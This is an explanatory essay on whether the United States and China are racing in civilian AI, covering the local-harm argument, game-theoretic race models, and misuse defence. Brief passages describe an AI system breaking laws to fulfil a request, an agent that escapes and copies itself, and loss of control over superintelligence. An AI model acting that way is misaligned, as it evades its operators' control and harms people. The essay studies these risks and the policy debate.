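# Are states likely to race each other in civilian AI? The evidence from regulation, adoption and public opinion in the United States and China

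## The claim that states are racing, and the argument against it

The United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence (AI), and American leaders routinely describe the two countries as racing each other. The White House declared in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, later said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Donald Trump responded the next day, in September 2026, that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI wins", the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

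Such statements alarm many people who worry about AI. If each government fears falling behind the other, each has a motive to let companies and public agencies build and use AI quickly, and to drop the safety rules that slow them down. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that, leaving military AI aside, there is "no straightforward reason to expect arms races between countries". Their main reason is that when a country regulates AI badly, the accidents mostly hurt that country.

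### Why a government might race

The Trump administration's reason, according to the White House's *AI Action Plan* web page, is that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" (roughly, the models plus the chips, data centres and customers around them) will set the world's standards and collect the economic and security benefits. The administration's list of ways to speed up innovation begins with removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and also calls for wider use of AI in business and government. Axios, in *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), read the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants. That reading is fair but incomplete, since the list also includes research on controlling AI systems and better ways of testing them. Trump took a harder line at the United Nations in September 2026, where he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI,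 according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*.

Some scholars accept that a race is on. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He argues that only money and physical limits constrain them.

Others doubt that there is anything to win. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line and that rivals copy and reverse-engineer each advance, so a leader who speeds up may just make the follower speed up too. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. The economist Jason Furman says in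 an interview by Sweet (2026), *Who’ll win AI race?*, that being first will probably matter only in some areas. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, complain that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked.

Governments could still race even if these doubts about the prize are right, because a government can cut safety rules to win a prize that does not exist. Arbel and Tokson think something like this is already happening. They argue that the idea of a race is central to the administration's turn against regulation, and they warn that talk of a race may create the rivalry it describes, because each side reads the other's investment as a threat and responds to it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it started regulating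 its own pace. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, fear of China becomes a permanent argument against rules, whatever the actual gap.

### What counts as an arms race

Narayanan and Kapoor define an AI arms race as two or more competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI "with inadequate oversight and control". The competitors can be companies, governments or armies, and the danger is that reckless ones drive out careful ones. States are in an arms race, then, when their governments let people build or use increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight because each fears the other's gain. This usually happens through a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards in turn because each fears falling behind a laxer one.

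Scholars of war use "arms race" in an older and narrower sense. In a 1979 article, Michael Wallace reserved the term for abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time. The countries must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign policies, and the growth must come from their rivalry rather than from domestic causes. Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25.

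Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that AI fails it. He granted that the United States and China are arguably rivals of comparable strength, but argued that military spending on AI was too small. Bloomberg Government had estimated US defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Private companies accounted for most investment in AI, but little of that went into weapons. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon.

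The spending estimate is old, and Scharre was careful to say "at present". A bigger limitation for civilian AI is that Wallace's test looks only at military budgets. A country could hold its defence spending flat and still let hospitals run untested software to keep up with a rival. Scharre allowed for this kind of race, writing that nations "may very well be in a technology race to adopt AI" across industries. He added that the larger long-term gains may come from uses outside the military, because productivity growth compounds. His precedent is the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew only 7 percent in Russia. A government that takes this history seriously has a reason to adopt AI quickly even if it has no plans to use it in weapons.

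The word "race" on its own has even more meanings. RAND, a US research organisation, counts five national contests: to build the most advanced AI, to turn it into military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market for it, and to manage its large-scale risks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes four types of race, one of which is an arms race. A country can compete hard in most of these contests without lowering its safety standards, and it would lose RAND's contest to manage risk if it lowered them.

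### Development, adoption and three kinds of harm

Civilian AI is AI built and used outside the armed forces and intelligence services. It includes commercial models that could also have military uses, so the boundary is hard to draw. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, warned in 2026 of losing "the AI arms race", arguing that AI models have become the decisive tools of attack and defence in cyberspace. Some of the same models also help ordinary customers write code.

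Development means building new AI models and methods, while adoption means putting AI to use in products, firms, public services and daily life. A company that trains a new language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is developing AI. A shopkeeper who uses that model to make a simple app for tracking stock is adopting it; Narayanan, in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, gives people making simple apps as an example of early adoption. Adoption can come long after development. Companies can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor insist, in a later guide to their essay published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that what matters is how many people use it, for how long and for what.

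AI can do harm in several ways, and the argument about states depends on keeping them apart.

An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that people were building, testing or using for an ordinary purpose. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One cause was that the developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that comes too late to be useful.

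Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes using AI. For example, a fraudster misuses a chatbot by getting it to write a convincing email that tricks an office worker into handing over a password.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. The robot then ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They call this misalignment, and they expect the owners to shut the robot down and redesign it. It would become loss of control only if the owners tried to shut it down and failed.

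The victims also differ, since a hospital with a bad sepsis tool harms its own patients, whereas a fraudster in one country can steal from people in another.

### The argument step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor start with companies, among which races to the bottom are common. Their historical examples include fire safety in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In these industries owners could save money on safety while workers or customers paid for it with injuries, and the racing stopped once regulation made the companies bear the cost. Countries, they argue, are in a different position:

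1. **Military AI is excluded.** It involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own, and they agree that it is a cause for concern.
2. **The concern is adoption, not invention.** They hold that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use. A contest to invent better models is therefore less worrying than a contest to use them carelessly.
3. **Accidents from lax rules fall mainly at home.** A government that allows unsafe AI onto its roads endangers its own people first. It cannot shift the cost onto outsiders as a careless company can, and for this reason they compare civilian AI to nuclear power and not to nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on foreign countries count as misuse, so they fall outside this step.
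4. **Regulation had not clearly slowed in either country.** This was their reading in April 2025. They cited the hundreds of AI bills in US state legislatures, and added that most high-risk industries already have strict rules that apply with or without AI.
5. **There was no rush to adopt AI haphazardly.** The talk of a race between the United States and China was mostly about building models.
6. **A government could still choose to bear the cost at home in order to win.** They call this "theoretically possible" in a conflict between great powers. They saw no sign of it, and they urged people who work on AI safety to keep up the pressure on policymakers.

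The argument concludes only that there is no straightforward reason to expect a race. A race could still happen, and the final step describes how. The statements about regulation and adoption date from April 2025, and even if they were right then, they may have been wrong a year later. The lasting part is the claim about where the harm from accidents falls, which we can call the local-harm argument.

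That argument holds only if governments feel the harm, and they may not. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a case that went badly. People blame its recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Harm from self-driving cars is easier to attribute, because a crash is visible and people know whose car it was. When regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, an aggressive self-driving company, it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Civilian AI will include products of both kinds, and domestic harm from those that resemble social media may do little to restrain a government.

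States have sometimes accepted deaths among their own people to gain a capability they wanted. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Thirty US servicemembers died in crashes during development, but the Defense Department continued the programme. The case is military, so it does not refute an argument about civilian AI, but it shows what a government may tolerate once it treats a technology as a matter of national security. American officials increasingly speak of commercial AI in those terms.

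A deeper disagreement is over whether developing AI is safer than adopting it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI, told the Associated Press that companies are building a mind at or above the human level without understanding what it wants. On this view, the danger may arrive well before hospitals and banks adopt the technology, so racing to develop it is already risky. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself, but they regard such catastrophes as speculative and expect outside safeguards to contain them. Anyone who rates that risk higher will find the local-harm argument much less reassuring, since a system that nobody can stop would not stay inside one country's borders.

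Misuse creates a similar gap, as the two authors acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They note that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares, not on harm staying local.

### What would count against each side

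Both views have testable consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor name one test, calling the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track". The other tests follow from each side's reasoning.

| Evidence | If states are racing | If the local-harm argument holds |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Both governments weaken, delay or block safety rules, and each does so because of the other | Both keep adding rules on the use of AI, at a pace that depends on accidents and politics at home |
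| Adoption | Hospitals, transport firms and public offices put AI into high-stakes work without proper testing, and governments waive checks to help them | AI spreads quickly where mistakes are cheap and slowly where they are costly, and the checks stay in place |
| Official statements | Officials name the rival as their reason for refusing particular safety rules | Race talk sticks to chips and models, and officials argue about safety rules in terms of harm at home |
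| Public opinion | People accept more danger at home in order to stay ahead | People want safety rules even at some cost to the lead, and blame their leaders for accidents |

Weaker laws alone would do little to prove that states are racing, because a government that dislikes regulation in general, or that listens closely to industry lobbyists, would cut AI rules even if it had no foreign rival. Wallace's old condition applies here too, so the change has to come from the rivalry and not from causes at home. Both countries also have to be loosening their rules. If Washington loosened its rules while Beijing tightened its own, the United States might well be taking a foolish risk, but the two countries would not be in a race to the bottom.

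Evidence of fast adoption needs the same care. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is consistent with millions of office workers using a chatbot to summarise their emails. But if a health regulator skipped clinical testing to keep pace with China, that would be strong evidence against their argument, even if only a few hospitals were involved.

Official statements are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because everyone agrees that American officials talk about a race. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that AI needs "some guardrails" and that the country must not lose its edge over China. Either side could cite that remark as support. Such statements become informative when an official links the rivalry to a decision on a specific rule.

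Public opinion matters because harm at home restrains a government only if the people harmed can punish their leaders. American voters can do that at an election. China's leaders face no competitive national election, so an accident would have to restrain them in some other way, perhaps through fear of unrest or the Communist Party's own wish to keep control of technology.

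## What theory says about when states cut safety to compete

The local-harm argument is about incentives, so we can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when it holds. A small example with invented numbers is enough to show where it stops holding.

### A worked example

Two rival states, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for civilian AI. If both are strict, each scores 0. A state that chooses lax rules gains g, for instance by taking over export markets, and its rival loses g. Lax rules also cause accidents, with an expected harm of h. A share s of that harm falls on the state that allowed it, and the rest falls on its rival.

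A state that goes lax therefore adds g to its own score and subtracts s × h. The rival's choice does not affect this sum, so going lax raises the state's score only if g is greater than s × h.

Suppose that g = 4 and h = 10, and that nine tenths of the harm falls on the state that causes it (s = 0.9). A state that goes lax then gains 4 and does itself 9 in harm. In each cell below, A's score comes first.

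| g = 4, s = 0.9 | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | −5, −5 |
| **A lax** | −5, −5 | −10, −10 |

A does better with strict rules in both columns, whatever B chooses, and the same is true of B. This is a simple version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It is a strong result because A has reason to keep strict rules without trusting B, signing a treaty with B or knowing what B is doing.

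If most of the harm spills over the border, so that s = 0.2, going lax still brings in 4 but causes only 2 in harm at home.

| g = 4, s = 0.2 | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | −12, 2 |
| **A lax** | 2, −12 | −10, −10 |

Each state now does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both end up with −10 when they could have had 0. With these values of g and h, the incentives switch at s = 0.4.

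In the last case the harm goes back home (s = 0.9), but the prize rises to 12.

| g = 12, s = 0.9 | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | −13, 3 |
| **A lax** | 3, −13 | −10, −10 |

The race returns even though nine tenths of the harm is local. If the prize, g, were larger than the harm, h, states would race even if all of the harm stayed at home. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this exception, so their argument depends on the size of the prize as well as on where the harm falls.

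It also matters that the gain comes at the rival's expense. If lax rules made A richer by 12 and left B no worse off, A would be weighing benefits against accidents, as governments do with cars and medicines. A might still take a foolish risk, but competition with B would not be the cause.

With g = 4, a government that ignores two thirds of the accidents among its own people acts as if s were 0.3 instead of 0.9, so it becomes lax about safety.

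### Skimping on safety to finish first

Most published models concern a contest with higher stakes than one over export markets. Later authors keep returning to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ (mu), and each team chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, there is a disaster.

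A team values building a successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, a team that reduces its care by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the prevailing level of care. But the reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when care equals µ/(e × n), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n.

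With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams cause a disaster 50 percent of the time and five teams 80 percent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

This is a problem for the local-harm argument, because the winner suffers from its own disaster as much as anyone else does and still cuts corners. Its motive is dislike of losing, which has the same role as g in the worked example. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) describes the opposite extreme, in which neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, so there would be no point in racing.

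When the ceiling µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains very little by skipping precautions. This may well be true of civilian AI, since a country with more chips and better engineers could stay ahead of a rival that skips safety tests. But that is a guess about the technology, and the model takes µ as given.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing teams' skills can raise the risk of disaster. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 2, the risk by their formulas is zero if neither team knows either team's skill, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

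That result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) assumed instead that a lead only improves the odds, and found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Their earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains how this changes the finding about knowledge. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and take more care, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Unless small leads are close to decisive, the first effect is stronger and openness makes the race safer.

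The draft also covers the case in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. The risk is higher in that case, partly because each side relies on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a technology promising a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for each state in a disaster, and somewhere between the two for losing, depending on enmity. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without risk, if its rival has not ended the race by then.

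Stafford and colleagues found that if enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the danger is greater while one state is behind than when the two are level. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much hope of winning, the danger peaks when they are level. They compare the states to runners. Two runners who are level have little reason to cheat, and one who is hopelessly behind gives up, but a runner who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cheating.

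*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency among players of a laboratory game. In every round, the unsafe choice earns more points whatever the other player does, but it adds to the player's own risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 each, multiplied by the probability of avoiding that loss. Always choosing safety therefore gives both players a higher expected score once the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent.

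Safety research can backfire in the model of Stafford and colleagues. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop holding back.

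The most important part of the paper for civilian AI is a short extension about private risks, in which a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. A state then has one less reason to hurry, because it no longer has to win quickly to stop its rival from causing a shared catastrophe, but both main findings still hold. As in the g = 12 case, a prize for coming first and a penalty for coming second are enough to produce a race to the bottom, even if no accident crosses a border. The paper's historical example is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

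So local harm does not rule out a race in theory. But the extension still assumes that the winner gains a decisive advantage over the loser, which is the assumption most in doubt for civilian AI. In the main model, when losing does a state little harm, both states wait until the technology is safe, and the risk of disaster is zero.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Game theorists call the second and third cases of the worked example a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the game in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although each would have done better if both had kept silent.

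A lot of writing about AI treats the race between states as an obvious prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this formally. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do.) In the model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability down, so every country cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for harm from accidents, so a country would cut safety even if it had no rival.

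*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries that can harm both. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them will reach AGI first. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below 50 percent. Coming first is worth D more than coming second. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared risk of a catastrophe.

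The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × D is greater than c. Suppose that x, the cautious country's chance of still coming first, is 30 percent and that D is 100. Accelerating alone then gains a country 20, before subtracting the shared cost, c. If c is below 20, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is above 20, neither wants to accelerate alone, but if one does, the other follows, because it would bear the cost even if it held back.

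A game of this second kind is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Both sides like joint restraint best, and each races only if it expects the other to. The prospects for restraint are better than in a prisoner's dilemma but worse than in the first table of the worked example, where a state keeps its strict rules even if its rival drops them. Being careful protects a state when harm is local, but it achieves much less when one careless country is enough to endanger everyone.

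Local harm can also produce a trust dilemma if a state wants to avoid falling behind more than it wants to pull ahead. For example, h could again be 10 and s 0.9, with a lead worth 4 to the state that gains it and −12 to the other state.

| Lead worth 4, lag costs 12, s = 0.9 | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | −13, −5 |
| **A lax** | −5, −13 | −10, −10 |

Each state's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If A expects B to be strict, it stays strict, because a payoff of 0 is better than −5. If A expects B to be lax, it goes lax too, because −10 is better than −13. A false rumour that Beijing had dropped its rules could therefore lead Washington to drop its own.

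Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, is this kind of trust dilemma. They start from the premise held by supporters of racing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might attack the project to stop it. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be a mortal danger to the country that built it if that country lost control. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

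These scores are illustrative, and another of their examples shows how easily restraint can fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not, and regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then go ahead, knowing that it risks human extinction.

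They propose verification as the remedy, and consider it feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Verification does not help much with civilian AI itself, which a country may be using in thousands of hospitals, banks and lorries. But governments usually publish their laws, so a rival can at least read the rules on civilian AI, though it may struggle to tell whether anyone enforces them.

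*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would race towards superintelligence and when they would trust each other. Each state chooses to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The result depends mostly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.

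Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. Under the model's formulas, both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between about 1.6 and 9 times as bad, they are in a trust dilemma. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 70 percent of the maximum, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 6. When one state is well ahead, it may also pause for safety while the laggard races to overtake it.

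The formulas are less exact than they look, because the 15 percent is an assumption and nobody has measured how governments weigh a catastrophe against a victory. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, though they point out that American parties, for example, compete with each other on a four-year election cycle. In a plain-language companion piece, *The Selfish Moratorium*, they concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

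Real governments can change course, which generally makes restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge. The firms always race when the danger is low, and slow down together without any outside force when it is high. At levels in between, either racing or slowing down together can sustain itself.

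In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes slowing down harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore helps, whereas it hurts in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

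Abraham and colleagues also studied repeated choices. If AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, the incentive to rush for it carries a ninth as much weight as the ordinary returns earned along the way. Cooperation becomes much easier to sustain if steady development earns more than hurried development in the meantime. Civilian adoption has many rounds and no obvious last one, which should favour caution as long as careful products sell at least as well as careless ones.

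All these authors ask whether racing would be in a state's interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, thinks that people constantly confuse this with the question of whether states are racing. She imagines a group of champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are in fact playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake. She also imagines cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

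Under her distinction, evidence that the US and Chinese governments were dropping safety rules because of each other would show that they were racing, but not that they had to race.

### What a decisive prize would change

People who think the race is unavoidable reply that the winner's lead may be permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that opposes this view, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Hunter Ash argues that AI cannot work like nuclear deterrence. A country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them and still retaliate if attacked. But for those who fear AGI, building it amounts to using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe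 is well above 50 percent.

We can check that number with the post's model. Let W be the value of winning, L the loss from a catastrophe, and q the probability that the winner loses control. A state that races while its rival holds back has an expected payoff of (1 − q) × W − q × L, compared with 0 if it holds back too. Racing alone is therefore the better choice only if q is below W/(W + L). If L is nine times W, the threshold is 10 percent. It reaches 50 percent only if L is as small as W, which is implausible if the catastrophe is human extinction.

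That formula does not include the cost of losing to the rival. Fear of losing can push a state into a race it expects anyway, but only the value of winning can make racing attractive against a rival who is holding back.

The reply is still logically valid. If W is large enough, or q small enough, the prisoner's dilemma returns. Katzke and Futerman answer that the prize and the danger grow together. An AI powerful enough to make victory permanent would also be the most dangerous one for its builder to lose control of, and a race leaves less time to work out how to control it. That seems right for superintelligence, but it would not reassure anyone who thinks control will be easy.

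A decisive prize is much harder to find in ordinary civilian AI. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors and companies rich but did not much change the balance of power, and all developed countries ended up with them. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. AI, in this account, is more like stealth bombers, where the country that is behind has slightly worse planes. The one exception in the essay is an AI that improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes unbridgeable.

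The essay dates from before GPT-5, and its author doubted this exception partly because computing power was often the limiting factor. Anyone who now expects AI to speed up its own development will give the exception more weight. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that US-China rivalry becomes more dangerous once AGI promises "wonder weapons" or a rival might strike first. Root adds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation if they accumulate.

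The local-harm argument therefore holds up reasonably well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, but less well for the most capable general models. Companies sell these models to hospitals and offices too, but a government that believes the next model might bring a decisive advantage could refuse a safety rule for it, even if the rule only concerned chatbots giving bad medical advice.

### What the models cannot show

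A model can only show what follows if g, h and s have certain values. Researchers choose those values or survey experts about them, and a small change in them can turn one kind of game into another.

The values may also differ between the two countries. Abraham and colleagues model the countries as identical but acknowledge that one could gain more from coming first or push more of the risk onto others. In the worked example, if s is 0.9 for both countries but A values a lead at 12 and B at 4, A goes lax and B stays strict, so there is no race to the bottom.

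Civilian AI also has no single value for g, h or s, since all three could be quite different for a rule on testing medical software and a rule on releasing frontier models.

Of these numbers, s is the easiest to investigate, because researchers can check who was hurt in past accidents and attacks. For h, there are records of ordinary accidents, but not of the catastrophes that dominate the models. The hardest is g, because it depends on how much a particular safety rule slows a country down and how much that delay helps its rival. Estimates of what the United States would lose by slowing down come largely from people already arguing for or against it.

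## Who is hurt when AI goes wrong: accidents, misuse and the comparison with nuclear power

If an American official dropped a testing rule for hospital software to help American companies beat Chinese ones, the change would endanger patients in the United States but not in China. The share of the harm that stays at home (s in the worked example) would be close to 1.

When a model helps criminals break into computers, the criminals and their victims can be anywhere. Suppose the damage from such attacks is proportional to each country's economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about a sixth, so s would be roughly 0.25 for the United States and 0.17 for China. Both are below 0.4, the level under which a state in the worked example became lax. These shares are only a rough guide, because real criminals look for victims who are rich and badly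 defended, but they show how far the incentive to be careful can weaken once harm crosses borders.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the local-harm argument only to accidents. How much the argument explains therefore depends on how many of AI's harms come from accidents, and on whether those harms stay within the country where the accidents happen.

### Accidents, and who bears them

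Governments sometimes protect their own people from automated systems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards rather than lowering them to speed up adoption. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within an hour, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Automated trading probably contributed to the crash. Neither case is a strong test of the argument, though, because Washington did not think it was racing a rival power to automate cockpits or stock exchanges.

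If an American company sells diagnostic software to a hospital in Brazil and the software fails, the patients it hurts are Brazilian. Brazil's government has a strong reason to test the product, but the American government has much less reason to. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about adoption, so it fits a government deciding what hospitals and drivers on its own territory may use. It fits less well when a government decides what its companies may build and sell abroad. This is a problem for the argument because a world that runs on American AI is a large part of the prize the Trump administration describes.

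### Misuse and the defence against it

A fraudster's requests can each look innocent, such as summarising an office worker's social media posts or writing a friendly email, and a model cannot distinguish them from a marketing department's requests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be a reliable defence. They want the main defences to be "downstream", at the points where an attack has to succeed: email filters, browser warnings, security training for staff and, in biology, checks on people who order dangerous materials.

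Downstream defence also changes governments' incentives. Neither Washington nor Beijing can make the other restrain its models, but a government that pays to secure its own hospitals and power grid protects its own people whatever its rival does. Although the harm from misuse crosses borders, much of the protection is local, so part of the local-harm argument still applies in a different form. However, this gives a rich country little reason to protect a poor one, or to hold back a model that mainly endangers people elsewhere.

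The journalist Derek Thompson doubted that this would be enough. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he praised the 2025 essay and thought it fitted the economic evidence so far, which showed average growth, low unemployment, and rising employment and wages even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. But if the essay is wrong and AI starts to improve itself, he wrote, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

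Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute. On their reading, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities can surprise even the people who build it, and thinks this justifies "extraordinary" government action, such as barring companies from selling models that are too dangerous. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it does the following:

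- restricts something because of harm that people expect, before any harm has occurred
- puts the burden on people who did not cause the harm, such as the maker of a tool that someone else misuses
- bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration

They do not rule out such measures, but they think each feature raises the standard of proof. They also object on practical grounds that limits on dangerous models would not last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet limiting their spread has still taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that both rival states and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can match the best models within months. A government that wanted more than a few months' protection would have to license models and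 control what researchers publish.

They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best precedent is software that hunts for security flaws automatically. These tools have been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. They also admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Resilience requires many agencies to work together over years, and they write that the US federal government has done little of this work.

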